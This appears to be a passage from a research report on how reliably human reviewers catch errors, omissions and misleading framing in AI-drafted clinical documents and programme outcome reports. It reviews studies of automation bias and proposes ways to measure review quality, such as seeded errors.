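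The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation. Asking them to look for spin before rating reduced the gap from 3.38 to 1.14 points, so a specific instruction may help where a general request for accuracy does not.

For outcome reports, reviewers need to check the model's input as well as its draft. If a programme manager's notes describe the results as "excellent", the model may repeat that judgement. A short summary can be riskier input than the full results. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested only one model, but found that in some fields the model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion.

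### Summaries for doctors, patients and payers

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026, not the Williams of the emergency summaries) comes closer to outcome reports because payers were among the intended readers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 completed trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, writing separate summaries for clinicians, patients and payers, 1,800 in all. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data.

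A single annotator scored 51 of the results on six scales from 1 (a clear violation) through 2 (a minor issue) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims scored worst, averaging 1.55. Selective reporting, the scale closest to framing, averaged 2.71, so the problem was probably either mild or uncommon, though Williams takes the score as a sign that the models tended to present results favourably. Scores were similar for all three audiences.

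Williams also used a program to score all 1,800 summaries by estimating whether each sentence follows from the trial record. The program's scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). All of these figures are rough because they are based on one annotator and 51 cases. Still, an organisation would need much better evidence than this to replace the reviewer with such a score.

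### Can a model find spin?

Trial authors sometimes promise to measure one outcome and then report another that had better results. To find such switches, a system has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. Ajdovec and colleagues tested this small part of the task. The system should match "glycaemic control" with HbA1c, for instance, but not "systolic blood pressure" with the broader "blood pressure".

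The best system took a majority vote among three small open models and was right on 90% of 2,496 pairs. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the pairs did not match, so always answering "different" would have scored 79%. When the system declared a match, it was wrong about a quarter of the time, and each such mistake could hide a switched outcome. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78. Older language models that other researchers had trained for the task scored between 0.87 and 0.90, but on a version of the data that still included duplicates.

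The experiments date from the academic year 2024/25 and were limited to models that fit on a single graphics card, so larger models may do better. In the study by Yun and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time about whether cancer abstracts contained spin, compared with an average of 67% across the 22 models. Neither study included a report on a programme's own patients. A tool that only compares outcomes would also pass "cut admissions", because the programme did measure admissions.

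*meta-pipe* (2026), an automated system for writing research reviews, scans its own text for 12 patterns of overclaiming, including causal verbs used to describe studies without randomisation. A similar scan of a hospital's outcome report would flag "cut" and "brought", but it would need access to the table to detect the missing 160 patients.

### Hard cases

Suppose the diabetes programme also recorded episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, which rose from 4 to 11, and the draft mentions this in its last line. The statement is true and the insurer can read it, but its position may still mislead, depending on the rest of the report. If the programme lists its results in an order it agreed with the insurer beforehand, the last line is a fair place. If the opening paragraph calls the programme safe, or the insurer's board will see only the first page, the reader will probably reach a false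 conclusion. Lazarus and colleagues found too little attention to harm in 27% of the abstracts they examined. One abstract described a change of medicine as "well tolerated" although 45 of 116 patients had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment.

Writing "no significant difference" as "equally effective" is a clearer error. A result that isn't statistically significant means that the study could not rule out chance, so the two treatments may still differ. One paper in the Lazarus sample described deaths after two kinds of heart valve as "statistically similar", although 69.3% of patients with one kind and 56.6% with the other were alive after 20 years. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from a death rate 21% lower to one 86% higher. To claim equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter,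 then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

The opposite wording can also mislead. In an example from Yun and colleagues, the version without spin replaces "as effective as" with "not more effective than". A reader could take that as proof that the new treatment has no advantage, which the trial didn't show either. "The trial did not show that A was more effective than B" is safer. Writing that admissions in the diabetes programme "stayed the same" could mislead in the same way, because the interval for the change runs from a 53% fall to a 37% rise, assuming the admissions were independent of each other.

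In their generalisation study, Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising research partly because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That statement can mislead, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced broad conclusions for 40 of 100 medical abstracts, while only 20 of the originals contained such conclusions.

A hedge such as "the programme may have reduced admissions" is hard to judge because it is true, but could be said of almost any programme, and a hurried reader will remember "reduced admissions". The hedge is useful only if the report explains the doubt, in this case small numbers and no comparison group.

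### Is framing a matter of taste?

Some authors will object that a reviewer who changes "cut" to "fell" is only imposing a preferred style, and research on spin partly supports them. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on spin and found that researchers' definitions of it varied considerably. *Spin on adverse effects in abstracts of systematic reviews of orthodontic interventions* says that assessing spin isn't easy and reports that its two raters did extra practice rounds before they began. If trained raters need that much preparation, a programme director can reasonably ask why one reviewer's reading should prevail.

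When the director likes a sentence and the reviewer doesn't, the best reply is to test its conclusion and leave its tone aside. Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution relying on an AI system's output should state the exact claim, supply the evidence for it and explain its limits. A reviewer can do the same with a sentence in a draft. For example, "The programme prevented one in five admissions" is a claim about what would have happened without the programme, and the accompanying table contains no information about that.

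Written criteria also help people agree. In the generalisation study, a researcher who didn't know which texts came from models coded 100 of them independently. Agreement with the main coders was between 0.79 and 0.95, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coders were identifying features such as tense and missing quantities, which is easier than judging whether a reader would be misled. Reviewers of outcome reports should therefore expect less agreement.

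Some disagreements will remain because they are about values. The director may call 1.5 fewer admissions per 100 patients "substantial" where the reviewer would write "modest". The report can leave out both adjectives and give the insurer the two rates.

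## How many errors reviewers catch, and why they miss the rest

A detection rate is the share of a draft's errors that review finds, so measuring it requires someone other than the reviewer to know every error in the draft. Few researchers have designed experiments this way. More often they compare reviewed documents with unedited drafts or with documents written from scratch, which can show that review improved the text but not how many errors it missed. All the document review experiments described here used messages or reports about a single patient, so none gives a detection rate for reports on groups of patients.

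### Experiments that counted the misses

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, to 20 primary care physicians from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The researchers checked whether the physicians addressed the error before "sending" the reply. According to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four.

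According to a digest by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors in each of the four drafts. The misses were spread fairly evenly, so one unusually well-hidden mistake can't explain the average. In a survey, 90% of these physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

Four errors are a small sample, and a different four might have been easier or harder to find. The study was also a simulation with no real patients. The researchers could count only corrections, so a physician who noticed an error but left it in was counted as having missed it. Either way, the recipient gets the error, as in the London case, where the summariser reportedly spotted the false diagnoses but then saved the wrong version.

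In a more recent trial, the detection rate depended heavily on the kind of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 preprint in which researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from templates as usual, while an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) drafted the other group's on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with model-drafted documents.

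Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left many errors uncorrected. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support (82%) and corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). Both rates are uncertain because there were so few errors, but their 95% confidence intervals, roughly 61–93% and 13–48%, do not overlap. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because several errors may come from the same document or doctor.

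Across both kinds, 20 of the 44 errors remained in the final documents, although clinicians had edited most of the drafts. None of the discrepancies in the final records counted as seriously consequential, but zero cases in 58 model-drafted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

### What editing does to a draft

Review clearly improved AI drafts in a Kyoto study. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomised 21 physicians in a hospital eye department, and 17 took part. Each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients in February and March 2025. Eight physicians edited drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and nine wrote from scratch using the same templates. Eye specialists then scored the documents without knowing which group each came from.

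The results from Seoul are more mixed. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then took an hour's break and edited a model's drafts for the same cases. The team used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, which they had trained further on the hospital's notes. Three other emergency physicians rated each note without being told how it had been written.

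| Study and score | Unedited draft | Written from scratch | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takayama and colleagues: summaries, overall (0–10) | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Takayama and colleagues: referrals, overall (0–10) | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Song and colleagues: completeness (1–5) | 4.34 | 4.03 | 4.23 |
| Song and colleagues: correctness (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.20 | 4.38 |
| Song and colleagues: conciseness (1–5) | 3.98 | 4.11 | 4.23 |

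The Kyoto scores suggest that physicians fixed a lot in the drafts, but nobody counted the errors they found or missed, and higher scores could also reflect better wording. Only one specialist scored each case, and two of the specialists had written the simulated records. Edited drafts had a statistically clear advantage over documents written from scratch for referrals but not for summaries. Editing did not reliably save time. It took about a minute less than writing from scratch for summaries and almost a minute more for referrals, and both differences could be due to chance.

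In Seoul, raters scored the edited notes only about a tenth of a point lower than the untouched drafts on completeness and correctness. This may not mean that the doctors made the drafts worse, because the raters saw each untouched draft six times and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts, but no other difference was significant.

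If the small drop in completeness is real, it is probably because the physicians shortened the text. Shortening is often good editing, but cutting a fact that the recipient needs creates an omission. Review can therefore add errors as well as remove them, and anyone comparing drafts with final versions should check for both.

Song and colleagues also searched the 50 drafts for errors themselves. They found one invented statement, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. A single error can't establish a detection rate. The conditions were also close to ideal, because each physician had written up the same patient earlier in the session and could rely on memory, which a reviewer new to the case can't do.

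In a New York University study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) took 100 hospital stays from December 2023, each with one summary by a physician and one by a model built into the record system. Ten residents, who did not know who or what had written the summaries, had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes for editing.

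The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and rated the model's as more complete, but found more confabulations (hallucinations) in them, by about one point on a ten-point scale.

The model's summaries may have ended up with more confabulations than the physicians' because they began with more or because the residents overlooked more of them. Without a count before editing, nobody can tell which. If the model's drafts began with ten confabulations and the physicians' with five, and the residents removed 40% from each, six would remain in the model's versions and three in the physicians', even though the residents had caught the same share of both.

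### Trusting the draft

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently, is the usual explanation for these misses. The clearest evidence comes from medical imaging. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% on those cases among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

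*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in pathology. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI helped overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's. Earlier research in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

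The 7% can't be compared with the two thirds in Biro's experiment. It covers only cases where the pathologists had first reached the right answer on their own and then changed their minds, whereas a reviewer who starts with the draft hasn't formed an answer beforehand.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the pull that the first figure a person sees has on their final judgement. A common measure is the weight of advice:

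weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

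The effect could be stronger or weaker in document review than in imaging. It could be stronger because a reviewer has to open the record and find the right passage, which makes it more tempting to skip the check, whereas a radiologist sees the image alongside the suggestion. It could be weaker because a reviewer can settle whether the average HbA1c was 7.6% or 7.9% by opening the table, whereas estimating the percentage of tumour cells takes judgement.

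None of the document experiments isolates automation bias. The high trust ratings in Biro's survey are consistent with it, but they can't show that trust caused the misses. To test that, researchers would have to give reviewers the same errors in a draft labelled as a model's and in one labelled as a colleague's.

There are also reasons to doubt that it matters whether a machine wrote the draft. The New York residents changed less of the model's text even though they did not know which summaries it had written. In another experiment, by Gaube and colleagues and cited by Roy and colleagues, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. People may find it hard to consider alternatives once they have seen a finished answer, whoever wrote it.

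Reviewers probably miss more errors when a draft is well written. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes a trial in which well-structured but fabricated research abstracts persuaded acute care doctors. Reviewing a draft is a different task, because a doctor reading an abstract doesn't usually have the study's data at hand. Still, the trial suggests that medical training is a weak defence against false but well-written text.

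The evidence on whether experience helps reviewers is mixed. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Yet Roy and colleagues also cite a study of older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best. Assigning a senior doctor to the review is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

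### Errors that sound right, and facts that are missing

A busy doctor can check each statement in a draft against the record, or read straight through and stop at anything that sounds wrong. The second method is much faster, and it works well for catching a mention of a splint the doctor never applied, but it doesn't work for errors that sound as reasonable as the truth.

This could explain the gap in the paediatric trial. A doctor who has just treated a child is likely to notice advice they never gave, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation may be easier to miss because it still produces a real medical term in a sensible sentence. Yesil interprets the result similarly, but he reports no observations of what the clinicians looked at while they reviewed. Some clinicians may also have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it seemed harmless.

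Memory helps less with a group report. An analyst may know roughly how the diabetes programme is doing, but an HbA1c of 7.6% will seem as plausible as 7.9%. A reviewer reading for plausibility would probably catch an HbA1c of 79% but miss most smaller mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues similarly note that difficulty verifying a machine's output may contribute to automation bias.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing on the page sounds wrong. In the Seoul study, Song and colleagues found six omissions in the 50 drafts and checked whether the physicians had left out the same items when they wrote from scratch. In 21 of 36 notes, they had. The team took this as a sign that the items were minor, but it could also mean that doctors tend to overlook the same things as the model and so are unlikely to notice what is missing. The paper doesn't report how many physicians put the missing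 items back when they edited the drafts, which would have given the detection rate.

Reviewers do catch some omissions. In the Stanford pilot, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechTarget reports that they flagged omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. These physicians were treating the patients, so they knew what the summaries should include. But the figures count only the errors they noticed, and nobody established how many omissions they missed.

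Omissions that reviewers miss can leave recipients without information they need. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026), a study of discussions among clinicians, describes an online medical forum post by someone at a rehabilitation unit who had received an AI-generated discharge summary. The summary was well written and listed the medicines, but it left out the reasons for an unusual combination of painkillers and for the dose of an anticonvulsant. It also left out whether the patient had had a seizure. The recipient could already see from the medication record what the hospital had given, but needed to know why. If anyone reviewed the summary before it was sent, they did not add the reasons.

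### Time pressure and rare errors

None of the document experiments gave some reviewers more time than others, so they don't show whether hurried reviewers miss more errors, though that seems likely. All the New York residents worked under the same limits. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on that study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too short to spot subtle errors. That is plausible, but the effect of limited time can't be separated from the effect of not knowing the patient.

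The pathology experiment tested experts with and without a time limit. With the limit, they relied more on the AI overall. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their new estimates were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier research as divided, with some studies finding more reliance on automation under time pressure and others less.

The time available for review also depends on how much time managers believe the model saves. At Stanford, more than 65% of physicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes. If a hospital cut 15 minutes per summary from its schedules because some doctors believed they were saving that much, most of that time would come from other work, perhaps including checking.

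Rare errors may also be harder to catch. People tend to miss what they are looking for, such as a weapon in an airport X-ray, more often when it seldom appears. Attention also fades over a long watch. Subramanian and Rosner warn that hospitals need to plan for these limits on attention when they monitor AI tools over the long term. The evidence that rarity matters comes from other fields, and none of the document experiments varied how often errors occurred.

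Suppose one draft in 50 contains an error and the reviewer catches a third of these errors, as in Biro's experiment. At ten drafts a week, the reviewer finds an error about once every 15 weeks and misses two others in that time. Unless a recipient complains, the reviewer never hears about the missed errors, so quick reading could seem to work almost every time.

If people reviewing documents do become less vigilant when errors are rare, the published detection rates may be too optimistic for everyday work, because errors were common in the experiments. In Biro's experiment 22% of the drafts contained an error, and in the mammography experiment 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The published rates could also be too low, because a doctor who signs a real report about a patient they know has more reason to be careful than a volunteer in a simulation. Nobody has measured which effect is larger,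 so an organisation that wants to know its own detection rate has to test its own reviewers.

### Do better models make review easier?

Models have improved since several of these experiments, so reviewers should have fewer errors to find and let fewer through. In the San Francisco emergency study, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote far more error-free summaries than the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and both models are now old. For long hospital stays, the Stony Brook reviewers already preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, although UA.News reports that the researchers still want physicians to review and confirm each draft.

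However, the errors a better model still makes may be harder to catch. It may stop inventing hospital addresses before it stops misreading abbreviations, and a long run of good drafts gives reviewers less reason to look closely. The table uses numbers from the paediatric trial to show how these effects could combine. The first row is the actual result. The other two are hypothetical and assume a better model that makes no unsupported additions but still expands 22 abbreviations wrongly.

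| Case | Errors in drafts | Caught | Left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial | 44 | 24 | 20 |
| Better model, reviewers equally careful | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| Better model, reviewers stop checking | 22 | 0 | 22 |

If reviewers are as careful with the better model as with the worse one, the detection rate falls from 55% to 27%, but fewer errors reach the recipient. A falling detection rate is therefore not necessarily a bad sign. If reviewers relax completely, however, slightly more errors remain with the better model than with the worse one.

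A large improvement in the model can reduce errors more than human review does. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, two thirds remain at release, so a model that makes less than two thirds as many errors would leave fewer even without review. But this calculation counts every error equally, and one wrong diagnosis can do more harm than ten clumsy additions. It doesn't show which kinds of error the better model would still make.

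No available evidence settles the question. Researchers would need to give the same reviewers drafts from a weaker and a stronger model, with all the errors known in advance, and count the misses. The paediatric trial supports one part of the counterargument, because its clinicians missed some kinds of error far more often than others. But it used only one model, so it can't show that better models make more of the kinds of error that reviewers miss.

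Approval rates don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. In the study that Imperial College London describes, 12 doctors approved, with only minor changes, 92% of the summaries drafted by GPT-4o-mini and 70% of those written by clinicians. The AI drafts may well have been better, but approval would also be higher if their errors were harder to see.

A much better model will probably lead to fewer errors in the reports that are sent out, because reviewers catch so few errors now that missing more of them would not cancel out a large improvement in the drafts. It is much less certain that reviewers will keep catching the same share of the errors that remain.

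### Framing errors

None of these experiments measured how often reviewers catch framing errors, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The closest evidence is the Stanford feedback, where the omissions that physicians flagged included summaries that did not fully convey doubt about a diagnosis and others that mentioned an important detail without enough emphasis. Such summaries can mislead a reader even if every statement in them is true. TechTarget's account doesn't give the number of flagged omissions that were of this kind, and nobody counted the ones that the physicians missed.

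In the study of spin in cancer abstracts, spin slightly raised even the human experts' ratings of the treatment, so expertise did not fully protect them. This is only a hint about how reviewers miss errors, because nobody had asked the experts to check the abstracts against the trial's data.

Such an experiment would also be harder to run, because even trained raters disagree about what counts as a framing error. The researchers would first have to agree on a list of errors, whereas Biro and colleagues could decide which four drafts were wrong before the physicians saw them.

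There is good reason to expect reviewers to catch few errors. A reviewer who compares the diabetes paragraph with the table line by line will confirm the 20% fall in admissions but leave the word "cut" in place.

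## What makes a review substantive, and how to measure it

An insurer that receives the diabetes report sees a medical director's signature, but not the review behind it. People often treat the signature as enough, by an argument with three premises:

1. A qualified person signed the report.
2. A signature means that the signer reviewed the report.
3. Review finds the errors that matter.

If all three hold, the report is supposed to be safe to release.

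### From a signature to a safe report

The first premise is usually true and easy to check, but a signer can be qualified for only part of the report. A diabetes specialist knows what an HbA1c of 7.9% means for a patient, but may not notice that the figure "40% of patients" excludes 160 people.

The second premise often fails. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report by the UK data protection regulator on automated recruitment tools, describes a manager who was trained to review every applicant's score but only glanced at the applicants the software had marked red, then rejected them. ICO classed those decisions as solely automated, even though a person had clicked on each rejection. A director who glances at a draft report and clicks "approve" has done no more review than that manager.

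The third premise fails as a general rule. In Biro's simulation, physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Software engineers, who have measured their own reviews for decades, do better, but not well enough to support the premise. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents.

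The argument depends on a fourth premise, that before the report is sent, someone corrects the errors the reviewer found. According to the NHS account, this was the step that failed in London.

A signature identifies who authorised the release, which is useful if something goes wrong later. To judge whether the report is safe, an organisation also has to know what the signer did and how many errors that kind of review catches.

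### Six conditions

A review is substantive if the reviewer can find errors in the report and change or stop it because of them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) worked out what overseeing any AI system requires by asking what would make the overseer ineffective. They argue that the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and act on it, control over their own actions and attention, and the intention to reduce the risk.

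For an outcome report, these four requirements become the first five conditions in the table. The sixth has a different purpose.

| Condition | What can happen without it in the diabetes report |
|---|---|
| Access to the source record | The reviewer can't tell that 7.6% should be 7.9% |
| Enough time | The reviewer checks two figures and trusts the rest |
| Competence in both the clinical content and the statistics | The reviewer corrects 7.6% but accepts "cut" |
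| Independence from whoever gains by a favourable report | The reviewer notices the missing 160 patients and keeps quiet |
| Authority to refuse release | The reviewer objects to "cut", and the report goes out anyway |
| A record of what the reviewer checked | Nobody can tell later whether anyone opened the table |

A review without a record can catch just as many errors, but nobody else can distinguish it from a glance.

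Regulators have arrived at similar tests for automated decisions about people, such as refusing someone credit. According to the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human reviewer should review the decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. The organisation should also record the reviewer's involvement. These tests fit outcome reports well, whether or not the law requires them there.

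Reviewers need access to more than the material the model received. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes July 2025 guidance that requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not receive. In a hospital, that would include a scan result that never reached the drafting tool.

Listing the checks in a review and timing a careful person doing them is more practical than looking for a correct number of minutes, which nobody can give. The EU lets airport security staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, yet *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over that time. For discharge summaries, iatroX's *AI Discharge Summaries*, a blog post from a company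 with its own clinical AI product, suggests checks that include comparing medicines with the drug chart and confirming who will follow up each result still awaited.

Independence is harder to arrange. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that good software design may not stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing a system badly. A supplier whose fee depends on the results and an employee whose bonus depends on the contract both have such a conflict. But an outsider usually knows less about the patients. For a discharge summary, the treating doctor is probably the best reviewer, even though that doctor might prefer to leave out a complication. The case for an outsider is much stronger for a group report that determines a payment.

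A reviewer can have formal authority over a report but be unable to use it in practice. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the ability to act without fear of repercussions among the conditions for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. A "request changes" button is a pseudo-option if the system sends the report at five o'clock even if no one has answered the request.

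The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention* (2026) accepts lighter oversight where the risk is lower. An organisation might reasonably check only a sample of its routine letters. It shouldn't then describe all of them as human-reviewed, because spot checks leave some cases unchecked, as the ICO points out.

### Hard cases

A reviewer who reads the whole diabetes report, compares it with the table and changes nothing has done a substantive review if the draft was correct. To an outside observer, this looks the same as scrolling to the end and clicking approve. A note such as "recalculated both percentages, checked both denominators" makes it more likely that the reviewer checked the report, although people can write such notes without doing the work. The surest way to find out whether a reviewer checks drafts is to give them one that contains an error and see whether they catch it.

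Another reviewer makes many edits, shortening sentences and moving the admissions paragraph to the top, but never opens the table. This review is not substantive, however long it takes. The edits may even make the report worse if they shorten the sentence about missing results.

Dividing a review between people can also leave part of a claim unchecked. Suppose a nurse checks the clinical content, an analyst checks the figures, and the draft says a programme "cut admissions by 20%". The analyst confirms the 20% and the nurse confirms that admissions are a sensible outcome to report, but neither considers whether the programme caused the fall. Between them they have the necessary competence, but somebody still has to judge the whole sentence.

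A programme director can reasonably have the power to overrule a reviewer's objection, since reviewers make mistakes too. The review is still substantive if the report can't be sent until the director has answered the objection. The reviewer is only an adviser if the director can release the report without reading the objection.

### Why edits, approvals and minutes don't measure detection

Drafting software can easily log how many edits reviewers make, how often they approve a draft unchanged and how long they keep it open. Calculating a detection rate also requires the number of errors in the draft, which none of these figures provides.

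Suppose two reviewers each handle 100 drafts. Each corrects one error in each of nine drafts and approves the other 91 unchanged. The first reviewer's drafts contain 10 errors and the second's contain 40. Their logs are identical, but the first catches 90% of the errors and lets one through, while the second catches 23% and lets 31 through.

Another problem with edit counts is that most edits may concern style. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited most of the drafts and still left almost half of the errors. Some software companies treat an unusually low number of defects found as a sign of a poor inspection. El Emam and Laitenberger object that this works only if inspections vary more in quality than documents do. Otherwise, a careful inspection of a good document looks careless because it finds few defects.

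A high approval rate is a reason to investigate. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the UK regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is needed because reviewers should routinely agree with good drafts. Requiring every reviewer to change one draft in ten would instead lead to pointless changes.

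Review time is informative only when it is very short. Nobody can compare a six-page report with its source in 40 seconds, so a logged time that short rules out a real check. A logged time of 20 minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the report, since it may include a phone call.

### Comparing drafts and released reports with the source

In the most direct measure, a third person compares a sample of unedited drafts with their source records and lists the errors, without seeing what the reviewer changed. The same person then checks which errors remain in the released versions and whether they contain new ones. The software therefore has to keep the original draft, which some systems may overwrite.

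Suppose this reader examines 30 reports and finds 40 errors in the drafts. The reviewers removed 26 of them before release, left 14, and introduced three new ones. The detection rate is 26 / 40 = 65%, and the released reports contain 17 residual errors (errors still present at release), which an organisation that counted only corrections would miss.

The accuracy of the result depends on how well the reader finds errors. If the drafts contained 50 errors, and the reviewers also missed the ten that the reader overlooked, the true rate was 26 / 50 = 52%. As in any search for omissions, the reader should start from the source record, before opening the draft. The method also credits reviewers who delete a false sentence just to save space, which slightly inflates the rate.

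Reading every source record in full takes many hours, so most organisations could do this only for a small sample, perhaps twice a year.

### Seeded errors

A method that takes less work is to put known errors, called seeded errors, into drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. In the diabetes report, someone might change 7.9% to 7.6%, delete the sentence about the 160 patients, or replace "fell" with "cut".

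If reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, the detection rate is 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. A common formula for the 95% interval, due to Wilson, is

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

where p is the share caught and n is the number seeded. For 14 of 20 it gives about 48% to 85%. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow this to about 60% to 78%.

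The overall figure can also hide a weakness. Reviewers who caught all seven wrong numbers and five of six invented statements, but only two of seven omissions and framing errors, would still score 14 of 20. They would be a poor safeguard for a report whose main risk is a framing error such as the word "cut". Results should be separated by kind of error, which requires more seeded errors.

Airports have the most experience with this method. Their software projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-ray images of 1–4% of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. The idea is older than airport screening, and *One year later* (Schwaninger and Wales) traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Hospitals do not appear to have published results from seeding errors in everyday document review.

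In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones, so the scores measured a real skill but overstated it. Officers caught 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones, probably because some projected images look artificial and are easy to spot. A hospital should expect similarly inflated scores if its seeded errors are cruder than the model's own. The safest source of realistic seeded errors is a collection of real errors from its past drafts.

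In the airport study, Buser and colleagues needed about 100 tests per officer to compare individuals with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers and the rest from chance. For decisions with consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests per officer. A reviewer who handles ten drafts a week, with one seeded error in every 20 drafts, would need almost four years to reach 100 tests. Most organisations can therefore use seeding to estimate a whole team's detection rate, but not to rank its members.

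### Does seeding deceive staff, and could a seeded error get out?

Reviewers may resent working on drafts that their managers have secretly altered. The organisation can avoid most of the deception by telling them in advance that some drafts will contain seeded errors, without saying which. Airport officers know about the projected images and learn immediately whether they have found one. Some airports also reward or penalise officers for their scores. A hospital would do better to leave individual scores out of appraisals, because staff will then accept the tests more easily and the scores will usually be too imprecise to judge individuals.

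Reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful, which would make the measured rate higher than the rate before seeding began. This is a problem for a one-off study. If seeding is permanent, the extra care is a benefit, and regular seeds may also reduce reviewers' tendency to overlook rare errors.

The more serious objection is that a seeded error could reach a partner. Airport screening doesn't have this problem because the test gun exists only on the officer's screen, but a seeded error in a document is a real error until someone removes it. After the London case, it would be reckless to rely on a person remembering to do that.

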